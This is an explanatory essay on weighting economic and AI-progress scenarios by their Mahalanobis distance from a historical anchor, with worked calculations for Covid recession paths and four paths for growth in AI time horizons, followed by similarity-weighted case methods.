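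The likelihood halves with every 1.4 added to d and falls tenfold with every 4.6, so two paths whose distances differ by a few units can have very different probabilities.

In a path, the two entries might be growth in one year and growth in the next, so C also determines which orders of events count as normal. This depends on how far apart the compared periods are. Kritzman and colleagues take the changes "from one three-year period to the next three-year period", but the next period could start one year later or three years later.

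The two readings can give very different answers. Suppose yearly growth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the years are independent, and the anchor is average growth throughout. Three years of growth 1 point above average are then exactly as likely as a zigzag of 1 above, 1 below and 1 above. Using changes between paths that start three years apart gives both a score of 1.5, as it should. Using paths that start one year apart gives the steady path a score of 5 and the zigzag a score of 1, which makes the zigzag seem about seven times as likely. This happens because a single good year produces a rise in growth and then a fall, so two rises in a row look rare. For a scenario that begins where the anchor ends, it is probably better to use changes over the full length of the path.

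### Six paths out of the Covid recession

For their Covid-19 scenarios, Kritzman and colleagues used two variables for the United States, yearly growth in real GDP per person and yearly consumer price inflation. Their data ran from 1927 to 2019, and the anchor was the path from 2017 to 2019. They took the baseline scenario from Bloomberg consensus forecasts, then made five others by adjusting growth and inflation to fit a story, such as a depression or a W-shaped recession.

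*Scenario analysis tool predicts U-shape* gives all six probabilities. Each is proportional to e^(−d/2), so the reader can calculate how much farther each path was from the anchor than the U-shaped one.

| Scenario | Probability | d, compared with the U-shaped path |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped recession | 30% | same |
| Shallow V | 24% | 0.4 more |
| Baseline V | 22% | 0.6 more |
| Stagflation | 16% | 1.3 more |
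| W-shaped recession | 6% | 3.2 more |
| Depression | 2% | 5.4 more |

David Turkington, one of the paper's authors, had expected a lower figure for stagflation. Among the leading scenarios, only 0.4 separates the U-shaped path from the shallow V, so a slightly different growth figure for a single year could have reversed their order. Closing the gap between these two paths and a depression would take a much larger change.

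The results also depend on whether d is divided by the number of entries, as statisticians often do to make its average over the historical data 1. Kritzman and colleagues did not do this. If they had divided by six before calculating the likelihoods, the U-shaped recession would have received 19% and the depression 12%. Without this division, adding more variables or stages to a path tends to increase the differences in d and concentrate the probability on fewer scenarios.

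### What the anchor assumes

The formula compares each scenario with only one stretch of history, the anchor, although Kritzman and colleagues describe the score as similarity to historical sequences. The rest of the record affects the result only through C, so a scenario doesn't score well merely because it resembles a past recession. The Great Depression, for example, adds some very large changes to C. These make any big departure from the anchor look less unusual, but the score doesn't separately account for a depression having happened before.

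The formula squares the gaps between a path and the anchor, so a boom that lies as far above the anchor as a depression lies below it, year by year and in both variables, gets the same score. The procedure therefore can't show whether growth is more likely to speed up or slow down by a given amount. This is a serious limitation for AI takeoff scenarios, because people disagree about which is more likely.

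The likelihood is highest when d is zero, so the most probable path is a repeat of the anchor. This is a strong assumption. If the U-shaped path had a d of 4, adding a seventh scenario in which 2020–2022 repeats 2017–2019 would give the new scenario 69% of the probability and reduce the U-shaped path from 30% to 9%.

Nobody would have listed that scenario in 2020, when the economy had already shrunk. But the formula doesn't rule it out, because the anchor and C use no data after 2019. Knowledge of the recession affected the calculation only through the choice of scenarios.

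Kritzman and colleagues note that one could choose a different anchor, such as a more typical pattern if recent experience has been highly unusual and seems likely to pass. This assumes that things will return to normal rather than stay as they are. Either assumption may be sensible, but the planner has to choose one before calculating anything.

The meaning of "staying as they are" also depends on which variable the path records. Repeating the anchor means that the economy keeps growing at the same rate if the variable is its growth rate, but that it stops growing if the variable is its size. For AI, the path could similarly record either the number of times the time horizon doubles per year or the time horizon itself.

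### What the list of scenarios does

The final rescaling makes every probability depend on which other scenarios are on the list. In the Covid case, a U-shaped recession is the most probable single path, but the two V-shaped recoveries together have 46%. Whether the calculation favours a U or a V thus depends on whether one counts the two V-shaped paths as one outcome or two. Changing the list changes the answer further:

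| Scenario | Original list | Without the shallow V | With a near-copy of the U-shaped path |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped recession | 30% | 39% | 46% (two paths) |
| V-shaped recovery | 46% (two paths) | 29% | 35% (two paths) |
| Stagflation | 16% | 21% | 12% |
| W-shaped recession | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Depression | 2% | 3% | 2% |

These changes do not come from any new fact about the economy. The ratio between the probabilities of any two paths stays the same, however. When single paths are compared, the U-shaped path is 15 times as likely as the depression on all three lists. These ratios are the part of the result that does not depend on which list is used.

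Kritzman and colleagues know about the problem and give rules for choosing scenarios. The scenarios should cover a comprehensive range of outcomes, be spread fairly evenly, and fall on both sides of what one expects. They should also be distinct, because near-copies have understated and unstable probabilities and can lower the probabilities of the others. Following these rules takes judgment, so two careful analysts could still produce different lists.

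Another of their rules is that scenarios should be plausible. They write that a scenario whose values contradict both historical precedent and general market intuition will have a likelihood close to zero, which makes it useful for stress tests but less relevant to choosing a portfolio. This is the likelihood before rescaling. If every path on the list is far from the anchor, all the likelihoods are tiny, but step 6 still makes them add up to 100%. Adding 100 to every distance would not change the probabilities. Readers therefore can't tell from the final percentages whether the whole list is without precedent, so anyone who reports the percentages should report the distances too.

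Gaps in the list of scenarios can be just as misleading. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) weights scenarios differently. It starts from a statistical forecast of all possible outcomes and finds the mixture of scenarios that best reproduces it. The paper tests this method on scenarios that staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote in December 2007. These included a credit crunch but still covered the risk of a severe downturn poorly, and their weights differed sharply depending on which statistical forecast was used. The scenarios from December 2018 came much closer to covering the relevant risks.

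Unlike the procedure of Kritzman and colleagues, this approach can show that a list of scenarios is inadequate, because it compares them with something outside the list. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, also allows for an incomplete set. A simple way to do this would be to set aside a share chosen by judgment, say 20%, for paths that nobody has thought of, and use the formula to divide the other 80% among the listed scenarios.

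Breuer and colleagues distrust hand-picked scenarios for a related reason. Such scenarios can miss a harmful but plausible case and create an illusion of safety. They instead set a maximum distance and have a computer search every combination of values within it for the one that does the most damage to a bank's loans. This works when one can calculate the damage from the values, as with a loan portfolio. It would be much harder for a government preparing for AI, because governments have no agreed formula for the harm a given path would do.

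### Normal distributions and rare events

Step 5 converts distance to likelihood by assuming that the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several variables. Very large changes are extremely rare under this distribution, but they have been more common than that in economic history.

Each year the Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, which it describes as a path over 13 quarters. In *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios*, Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues (2025) averaged the paths used from 2014 to 2025 and compared the result with what happened from mid-2008. Unemployment followed almost the same course in both. Share prices fell by about 50% in the average scenario and 40% in reality, while the extra interest on riskier corporate bonds peaked at about 5.5 percentage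 points in the scenario and 6 in reality. They calculated no distance or probability, and they acknowledge that this part of their study relies on a single crisis, in which government support probably sped up the recovery.

Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran applied the Mahalanobis distance to the scenarios the Federal Reserve used during the pandemic and found them not remotely plausible under conventional statistical assumptions. Replacing the normal distribution with one based on actual data made the scenarios look more plausible, and adding the Covid-19 period to the data made them look more plausible still. Assuming a normal distribution can therefore make a recession much like a recent one look practically impossible.

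A newer example is CISDM's *2026 Geopolitical & Macroeconomic Inflationary Stress Tests* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It scores scenarios for financial markets by their Mahalanobis distance. Each scenario gives values for ten variables, including share prices, interest rates and the price of oil. CISDM divides each result by the number of variables, so a typical three-month period scores about 1. It then counts how many actual three-month periods between 2006 and 2026 had a higher score, rather than using a bell curve.

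| Scenario, after three months | Score | Share of past periods that were more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent inflation at 5% | 0.67 | 88% |
| Escalating conflict in the Middle East | 1.27 | 35% |
| Persistent inflation at 6% | 1.45 | 22% |
| Escalating conflict and a fall in AI shares | 2.05 | 9% |
| Extreme escalation | 4.11 | 1% |

The 2008 financial crisis scores about 6.9 on this scale, and the 2020 pandemic about 4.6. If the ten variables followed a normal distribution, the probability of a score above 4.11 would be about 1 in 90,000 or less, but about 1% of the historical periods scored that high. This difference is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from CISDM's method, which estimates a new covariance matrix for each date from only the previous three years and so makes the first months of a crisis look especially unusual.

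Unlike the percentages in the Covid case, those in the table measure how extreme a scenario is compared with the past, and they need not add up to 100%. The 88% for inflation at 5% means that this scenario would move markets less over three months than most past periods did, not that it has an 88% chance of happening.

The low scores for the inflation scenarios also show why paths matter. CISDM explains that the damage in these scenarios builds up over a year, so a measurement at three months captures only the beginning. With 6% inflation, for example, the S&P 500 falls by 25% over twelve months. A score for the whole path would also count the later months.

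### From a point to a family of paths

A detailed path represents a family of similar paths, but the formula calculates the likelihood of a single point. The height of the bell curve at that point is a fair guide to the family's probability only if the families are about equally large, but extreme scenarios tend to represent large, open-ended families.

In a simple example, one variable is normally distributed, the anchor is zero, and the two scenarios are a mild recession 1 standard deviation away and a severe one 2.5 away. Their likelihoods are 0.61 and 0.044, so the severe recession gets 7% after rescaling them to sum to 1. If the mild recession instead stands for every outcome between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations, and the severe one for every outcome beyond 1.5, the areas under the curve are 24% and 6.7%, and the severe recession's share rises to 22%. The formula gives only about a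 third of that share because it doesn't account for how many different outcomes count as severe.

The same may be true of the 2% for a depression after Covid-19, if "depression" means a slump at least as bad as the one on the list. Spacing the scenarios evenly, as Kritzman and colleagues recommend, makes the middle families more equal, but the outermost families still have no outer limit.

In *Soft Landing or Stagnation?*, Engstrom (2025) avoids this problem by estimating a whole distribution of outcomes, which need not be normal, and reading from it the probabilities of broad outcomes such as stagflation. In late 2022, the estimated chance of stagflation within a year was around 30%, and the chance of a soft landing was below 5%. By 2024 the positions had reversed. A planner who uses this approach has to define which outcomes count as stagflation, but doesn't have to choose one path to represent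 them.

### Can the procedure be tested?

All these calculations assume that the relationships in C are stable. Weisberger and Jeet (2020), in *The Probability of Recession*, found reason to doubt this when they examined a related index that Kritzman had helped to develop. The index uses the Mahalanobis distance to estimate whether current data resemble a recession. By their calculation, its probability of a US recession fell from 77% in late 2019 to below 3% by January 2020, largely because of movements in share prices and interest rates. The probability also changed substantially when they replaced the covariance matrix with simpler weights, and each past recession seemed to have its own covariances. Having few past cases from which to estimate C makes the problem worse.

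Kritzman and colleagues write that they would have liked to test their procedure but that "no observable baseline exists", meaning that nobody knows what probabilities a representative group of investors would have assigned to the same scenarios. They offer the procedure as a mathematical framework to replace a subjective process.

The arithmetic is objective in that anyone with the same inputs will get the same percentages. But people choose the variables, the anchor and the list, and a critic who dislikes the result can change any of these and recalculate. Czasonis and colleagues also show how to run the calculation in reverse, so that a planner who already has a probability in mind can find the smallest change to the scenario that makes the formula produce it. This helps planners see what their beliefs imply, but it also means that a scenario's probability may be the opinion the planner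 started with.

The missing baseline is also less of an obstacle than Kritzman and colleagues suggest. Comparing the formula's probabilities with investors' opinions would show only whether they differ. Testing the formula's accuracy would require calculating probabilities from many starting dates, using only the data available at each, and comparing them with what happened next.

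## A worked calculation for four AI paths

There is no published calculation for AI paths to draw on, so the one below is an original illustration. It applies the formula of Kritzman and colleagues to the OECD's four rules for how time horizon might grow. The stage lengths, spread and correlation are assumptions, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show which assumptions matter most.

### From rules to doublings

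Each path covers 54 months in three 18-month stages and specifies how many times the time horizon doubles in each stage. The first doubling takes 7 months on every path, and the pace is constant within each doubling. If progress continues at the same rate, every stage has 18/7 = 2.57 doublings. If progress stalls, the time horizon doubles once in the first stage and not again.

On the slowing path, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first five end after 7, 16.1, 27.9, 43.3 and 63.3 months. By month 18, two are complete and the third, which takes 11.83 months, has run for 1.9 months. The first stage therefore has 2 + 1.9/11.83 = 2.16 doublings. By month 36 the total is 3 + 8.07/15.38 = 3.52, which leaves 1.36 for the second stage. The same method gives 1.01 for the third stage.

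On the accelerating path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the first n doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The first two take 13.3 months, which leaves 4.7 months of the 18-month first stage. The third takes 5.67 months, so the first stage has 2 + 4.7/5.67 = 2.83 doublings. The totals at months 36 and 54 are 6.86 and 14.01 doublings, so the second stage has 4.03 and the third has 7.15.

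| Path | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total | Final horizon, starting from 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | 2.16 | 1.36 | 1.01 | 4.53 | 53 hours |
| Continues | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 7.71 | 480 hours |
| Accelerates | 2.83 | 4.03 | 7.15 | 14.01 | about 18 years of full-time work |

The accelerating path stops at month 54, and its horizon would become infinite at month 70. A fourth stage would run to month 72 and so contain infinitely many doublings, and the formula would give the path a weight of zero whatever the other inputs. Even within 54 months, the path goes beyond its intended range. In month 41 it passes a horizon of one month, where Hobbs and colleagues assume that the measure stops being useful.

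Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes in one place and 217 in another. The choice of starting horizon affects only the last column of the table, because the formula uses the number of doublings.

### Distances and weights

The anchor is the seven-month trend, with 2.57 doublings in each stage. The covariance matrix assumes a standard deviation of s doublings in every stage and a correlation of 0.5 between any two stages, so a path that is faster than the anchor in one stage is usually faster in the others too. If a path's gaps from the anchor in the three stages are u, v and w, the formula becomes:

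d = [2(u² + v² + w²) − ½(u + v + w)²] / s²

For the stalling path, the gaps are −1.57, −2.57 and −2.57. Their squares add up to 15.69, and the square of their sum is 45.08, so d × s² is 31.39 − 22.54 = 8.85. The likelihoods and weights then follow as before.

| Path | d × s² | Weight if s = 1 | Weight if s = 2 | Weight if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 8.85 | 1.0% | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| Slows | 3.07 | 17.5% | 33.2% | 29.3% |
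| Continues | 0 | 81.5% | 48.8% | 32.2% |
| Accelerates | 26.48 | 0.00014% | 1.8% | 14.1% |

The order of the paths is the same in every column. The steady path comes first because it is identical to the anchor, and the accelerating path comes last because its third stage is far from the trend. But the size of the weights depends almost entirely on s. A government could ignore the accelerating path if s is 1, when its weight is about 1 in 690,000, but not if s is 4, when its weight is about 1 in 7.

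The spread, s, has so much influence because the formula divides by s² and puts the result in an exponent. As s gets smaller, the steady path's weight approaches 100%. As s gets larger, each path's weight approaches 25%, so with a large enough spread the weights depend almost entirely on how many paths are listed.

Each distance can also be interpreted on its own. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019), a paper on finding scenarios that would hurt an investment portfolio, uses the chi-square distribution to convert a distance into the share of all possible scenarios that lie farther out. By this measure, the accelerating path can be practically impossible or quite ordinary, depending on s. For three stages and normally distributed variables, the share of paths farther from the trend than the accelerating one is about 1 in 130,000 if s is 1, 8.5% if s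 is 2 and 65% if s is 4.

### What the spread means

In the procedure, s is how much the number of doublings in a given stage typically changes from one historical path to the next. If s is 1, about two-thirds of future paths have between 1.6 and 3.6 doublings in any given stage, so AI progress rarely departs far from its trend. If s is 4, the range is −1.4 to 6.6, so almost any speed is normal.

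The low end of that range shows a flaw in the normal distribution, which allows a negative number of doublings. That would mean the best AI systems become less capable, which is hard to imagine without a catastrophe or a ban. Yet a spread of 4 implies a 26% chance of this in any given stage, and a spread of 2 implies 10%. Widening the spread to make acceleration more likely also makes decline more likely. A better distribution would rule out negative values but still allow large positive ones.

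Kritzman and colleagues estimated their covariance matrix from about ninety years of economic data, but METR's record of time horizons starts with models from 2019. Two successive 54-month paths take nine years, so the record does not yet contain even one of the changes that s is supposed to measure.

Comparing shorter periods gives a rough estimate of s. According to Lee, the time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The pace was 2.8 doublings per 18 months in the earlier period and 5.4 in the later one, a change of 2.5. If that change is typical, s is somewhat above 2. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the change could be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.7. The uncertainty in this one measurement covers the whole range of s in the table.

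Another option is to borrow the spread from other technologies. In the closest published example, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes using "lookalike" distributions where data on AI are scarce. For example, to model an AI-driven robot that picks goods in a warehouse, one could start with the picking times of older machines, add a small chance of extreme failure, and adjust both as data on the robot come in. Perrier addresses the risk of failures and losses in a business process, not the growth of AI capability. Warehouse operators also get new data every day and can soon replace the borrowed distribution, whereas a forecaster would have to wait years to learn whether a borrowed s was right.

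### How much depends on one rule

The low weight of the accelerating path says little about acceleration in general. With s at 1 and the other three paths unchanged, the alternatives of 3% and 30% that Hobbs and colleagues also considered give very different results:

| Each doubling is faster than the last by | Doublings per stage | Weight of the accelerating path |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.64, 2.87, 3.14 | 40% |
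| 10% | 2.83, 4.03, 7.15 | 0.00014% |
| 30% | infinite from month 23 | 0 |

Someone who asked whether AI progress would accelerate could therefore get almost any answer below one-half.

The weights also depend on how long the paths are. Most of the accelerating path's distance comes from its last 18 months. If all four paths stop after 36 months and s is still 1, the accelerating path's weight rises from 0.00014% to 16.5%, even though its first 36 months are the same. The lower figure applies to all three stages together, so a planner who cares mainly about the next three years should not use it.

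Some direct evidence counts against the accelerating rule, under which the time horizon grows roughly hyperbolically, approaching infinity at a fixed date. METR compared several curves with its data for models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. That comparison does not include the faster progress since then.

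### Moving the anchor

The seven-month trend was already a questionable description of recent progress when Hobbs and colleagues published their scenarios. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over an 18-month stage, these rates give 2.8, 4.2 and 6.2 doublings. All three rates describe past progress, and the formula doesn't specify how far back to measure.

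The anchor also depends on the test tasks, so it can move without any change in AI. The figure of 131 days comes from METR's suite of 228 tasks, while its earlier suite of 170 tasks gave 165 days for the same period. METR thinks the new suite is better.

The next table keeps s at 2 and uses two faster doubling times as the anchor, each held for all three stages. METR estimated the first, 3.6 months, in November 2026. The second, 3.07 months, is another estimate of the recent pace. The paths still follow the OECD's rules.

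| Doubling time of the anchor | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16.2% | 33.2% | 48.8% | 1.8% |
| 3.6 months | 2.8% | 16.7% | 64.5% | 15.9% |
| 3.07 months | 1.2% | 10.9% | 59.1% | 28.8% |

Moving the anchor from 7 to 3.07 months multiplies the accelerating path's weight by 16 and cuts the stalling path's weight to less than a tenth. On the "continues" path, the horizon still doubles every seven months, which is less than half the speed of the new anchor, so that path's 59.1% is now the probability of a sharp slowdown.

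No path on the list keeps up the 3.07-month pace. Adding a fifth path that does gives it 82% of the weight and reduces the seven-month path to 11% and the accelerating path to 5%. This is another case of an incomplete list, caused here by new data. The OECD's four paths were reasonably spread out around a seven-month trend, but three of them lie entirely below a 3.07-month trend.

In the bottom row, the seven-month path still gets a higher probability than the accelerating path, even though its total is further from the anchor's. Over 54 months, the anchor has 17.6 doublings, the accelerating path 14.0 and the seven-month path 7.7. The seven-month path ranks higher because the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between stages. It falls short of the anchor by the same amount in every stage, which is common when stages tend to be fast or slow together. The accelerating path falls short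 in two stages and overshoots in the third, which is rare in that case. If the stages are independent, the accelerating path gets 90% and the seven-month path 9%.

With the original anchor, the correlation hardly matters. Setting it to zero raises the probability of the accelerating path from 1.8% to 3.1%. An analyst who tested the correlation only against the seven-month trend might dismiss it as a technicality and then misread every later update.

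We have reason to expect the anchor to keep moving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic at 1.9 times in benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmark scores are not time horizons, but the same speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months, with a range of 2.5 to 4.7. At a correlation of 0.5 and any value of s, the accelerating path overtakes the seven-month path once the anchor's doubling time drops below about 2.7 months.

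Ordinary errors in measuring how long people take on the test tasks are a smaller concern. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Shortening the seven-month anchor by 10% raises the accelerating path from 1.8% to 2.4% if s is 2. The horizons were less reliable, and one plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the number of doublings, which is a good reason to record paths in doublings.

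### Hours, minutes and doublings

Using hours instead of doublings would change the distances. The final horizons alone are enough to show this:

| Path | Gap from the seven-month trend, in hours | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | −475 | −6.7 |
| Slows | −427 | −3.2 |
| Accelerates | +37,200 | +6.3 |

The stalling and accelerating paths end up about equally far from the trend when measured in doublings, but in hours the accelerating path is 78 times as far away as the stalling one. Because the formula squares the gaps, the accelerating path's d is about 6,100 times as large. A standard deviation that makes a stall look unremarkable therefore makes acceleration look impossible.

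Switching from hours to minutes makes no difference, because it multiplies both the gaps and the standard deviation by 60, and the two cancel: (60u)²/(60s)² = u²/s². Any other change that stretches the scale evenly or moves its zero point also makes no difference. Going from hours to doublings means taking a logarithm, which compresses large values more than small ones, so the gaps change by different factors and no longer cancel with the standard deviation.

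What counts as a continuation of the recent past also depends on the scale. The best time horizon grew by about 12 hours between March 2023 and February 2026, but on the steady path it grows by about 400 hours in the third stage alone. Even a continuation of the trend is therefore unprecedented when measured in hours. Doublings are the better choice here because the horizon has tended to grow by a similar factor in similar periods, so past changes are at least roughly comparable with future ones.

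However, some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

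This affects s because the progress from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell mostly within the flat stretch. Difficulty therefore rose less than the 3.3 doublings suggest, and the speed-up that followed was correspondingly larger. A path could record difficulty instead of doublings. The difficulty scale has no natural unit or zero point, but the formula's result doesn't depend on either.

The harder problem is that we know how to convert time to difficulty only for tasks like those in METR's suite. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and the steady path passes 16 hours after about 20 months. Treating every doubling above 16 hours as an equal step is another assumption, and 11 of the accelerating path's 14 doublings are in that range.

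## Other ways to put probabilities on paths

When people look to history for guidance, they usually have in mind what happened after earlier periods that looked like the present. Case-based methods count those outcomes, which the distance formula leaves out. Other forecasters don't rely on resemblance to the past and instead simulate the causes of progress or ask experts.

### Counting similar cases

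A doctor who wants to know a patient's chance of recovery could look up how often earlier patients of the same age, sex and heart condition recovered. With enough details, no earlier patient will match. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, propose counting all the earlier patients but giving more weight to the similar ones. The probability of an outcome is then

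p = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the similarity of past case i to the present one, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred in that case and 0 if it did not. If all cases are equally similar, p is the ordinary frequency.

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how AI will progress over the next few years, and finds five older technologies that once reached a comparable point. The cases and numbers here are invented.

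| Case, oldest first | Did it help to build its own successors? | Similarity to AI | What progress did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.5 | Accelerated |
| B | No | 0.3 | Slowed |
| C | Yes | 0.4 | Accelerated |
| D | No | 0.2 | Slowed |
| E | Yes | 0.6 | Continued at the same pace |

The similarities add up to 2.0, and the two cases that accelerated account for 0.9 of that, so acceleration gets 45%. Steady progress gets 30% and slowing gets 25%. Without the weights, the figures would be 40%, 20% and 40%.

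The possible paths for AI appear only in the last column, as outcomes. The similarity measure compares the technologies' circumstances before those outcomes, whereas the distance formula compares a path with the anchor. A path that breaks sharply with the recent past can therefore get a high probability here if similar circumstances have led to such breaks before.

The formula follows from a few assumptions. The main one is that if two sets of cases give an outcome different probabilities, the sets combined must give it a probability somewhere in between. In the example, A and B alone give acceleration a probability of 62.5%, the other three cases give it 33%, and all five give it 45%. Billot and colleagues prove that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, anyone whose beliefs obey this rule and some milder conditions must have probabilities that equal a similarity-weighted average.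 Wang (2019) extended the proof to cover cases that point to the same probabilities, as A and C do.

Under this rule, nobody can learn anything from the combined evidence that neither set shows alone. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) gives an example in which five past observations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. Most people would predict 6 next, but a weighted average of the five can never exceed 5, so the formula misses the trend.

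This is a serious limitation for forecasting a takeoff. If the outcome is the level of capability, the formula can't predict a level that no past case reached. Recording whether progress accelerated, as in the table, avoids the problem, but only because that category includes both modest and explosive acceleration. If the forecaster defines the outcome as a technology that surpasses people at every kind of mental work, its probability is zero, because no past technology has done that. Billot and colleagues accept a probability of zero for outcomes that have never occurred, at least when the database is large.

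They intend the formula for large databases. With only one case, it gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%, however poor the match. More generally, dividing every similarity in the table by 100 would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the result is the same whether the five cases are close analogues or barely comparable. As with the distance formula, forecasters should therefore report the similarities as well as the probabilities.

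### Fitting the similarities to the record

The forecaster in the example simply chose the similarities. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) point out that this leaves open where a similarity function should come from. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler estimate it from past data. They let similarity fall exponentially with distance, much as Kritzman and colleagues do with likelihood, and give each feature of a case its own weight in the distance. They then predict each past case from the cases before it, and choose the weights that make the actual outcomes most likely.

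With one feature and a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation is short. Take the feature in the table, whether the technology helped to build its own successors, and ask only whether progress accelerated. When predicting a case, let earlier cases with the same answer count fully and let the others count as a fraction, q. With A and B as the starting record, the formula gives the following chances to what actually happened:

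- C accelerated, which had a chance of 1/(1 + q).
- D did not accelerate, which had a chance of 1/(1 + 2q).
- E did not accelerate, which had a chance of q/(1 + q).

The product of the three is largest when q is about 0.39, so a technology without the shared feature should count about 39% as much as one with it. AI does help build its successors, so its chance of acceleration is 2/(3 + 2 × 0.39), or 53%.

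Before case E was added, the best value of q was zero and the chance of acceleration was 100%. Adding that one case brought the chance close to 50%. *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models* (Lieberman, 2010) proves that the estimated weights converge on the true ones as the number of cases grows, if the data come from such a process, but five cases are too few to rely on that result.

There is also reason to doubt that technologies follow such a process. Gilboa and colleagues have in mind things like house prices, which depend on what buyers and sellers think, and they do look at the prices of similar houses. Chip designers, by contrast, don't make progress by averaging the histories of earlier technologies. The method can still work for technology as a general statistical tool, but the fitted similarities then describe a pattern in the data, not its cause.

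With fitting, the forecaster no longer rates each case but still makes several smaller judgements: which cases to include, which features to measure and how to define the outcome.

Gilboa and colleagues also describe a version for data over time, which comes closer to comparing paths. To forecast next quarter's economic growth, it compares the last few quarters with every earlier run of the same length. It then averages the growth that followed each run, giving more weight to the runs most like the present. Fitting the model to data shows how many recent quarters matter and how much each one matters. A forecaster could replace growth with doublings of AI's time horizon and repeat the step to build a path. But METR's record is too short to contain many earlier runs, so most of the matches would have to come from other technologies.

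### Giving unusual cases more weight

An investor who expects weak growth might look at how shares performed in past periods when growth was below some threshold. This treats a period just below the threshold and a deep slump as equally informative. *Portfolio Construction When Regimes Are Ambiguous* (Kritzman, Kulasekaran and Turkington, 2023) instead weights each period by its "relevance", a measure that Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington developed earlier.

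Relevance is similarity plus a premium for being unusual. The argument for the premium comes from information theory, in which a rare event carries more information than a common one. With several variables, both parts use the Mahalanobis distance. With one variable, suppose the past case is a standard deviations from the average and the present is b standard deviations from it:

- Similarity is −(a − b)²/2.
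- The premium is (a² + b²)/2.
- Relevance is their sum, which simplifies to a × b.

If investment in a technology is now 2 standard deviations above average, a past case at the same level has a relevance of 4, and one at 3 standard deviations above average has a relevance of 6. An average case has a relevance of 0, and a case 1 standard deviation below average has −2. Giving the more extreme case more weight than the exact match makes sense if the effects of heavy investment show up most clearly in the biggest booms. It could mislead if those booms worked differently from the rest, for example because a government paid for them in wartime.

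The method predicts by starting with the average outcome and adjusting it up or down according to what happened in each case, in proportion to the case's relevance. If it uses all the cases, the prediction is the same as that of a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. The method can therefore follow a trend. Given the values 1 to 5 in order, it predicts 6. Kritzman, Kulasekaran and Turkington usually keep only the cases above some threshold of relevance, because the least relevant ones tend to be less reliable, and they mention a statistic that can help set the threshold.

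They see the method's ability to handle conditions that have never occurred as a practical advantage. That would be valuable for an AI takeoff, but the estimate is then an extrapolation, which is reliable only if the relationship in past data continues outside the range of those data. A straight line also has no upper or lower limit, so a "probability" calculated this way can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

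The method gives AI a 67% chance of acceleration when applied to all five invented technologies with the same single feature. The simple frequency gave 40%, the hand-picked similarities 45% and the fitted ones 53%. The choice of method can therefore change the answer by 27 percentage points on the same cases.

### Structured analogies

All these calculations need a table of cases with measured features, and nobody has a large one for technologies that resemble AI. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a procedure, called structured analogies, that draws on experts' knowledge of history instead:

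1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. Several experts, working separately, name as many similar past situations as they can.
3. For each one, the expert notes the similarities and differences and rates the overall similarity, for example from 0 to 10.
4. The expert states which of the listed outcomes corresponds to what happened in that case.
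5. The administrator converts the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case.

The experts supply the cases and the ratings, and a fixed rule turns these into a forecast. This matters because people who use analogies informally often start with a conclusion and then look for a case to support it. An expert who rates airliners as the best match for AI has in effect forecast a stall, even if they would have given a different forecast when asked directly.

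The choice of rule affects the forecast. Suppose an expert rates possible analogies for AI, giving airliners, whose speeds levelled off, a 6 and DNA sequencing, which accelerated, a 4. Using only the highest-rated case leads to a forecast that AI will stall. Using the ratings as similarities in the formula of Billot and colleagues gives a 60% probability of a stall and 40% of acceleration. The formula is more useful for paths because it keeps the less likely outcome.

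The OECD gives one analogue per path, but experts using this procedure can name any number. Ten experts might name a dozen technologies that slowed down and only one that accelerated. That imbalance would be evidence about which path is more common, though it might also reflect which histories the experts happen to know.

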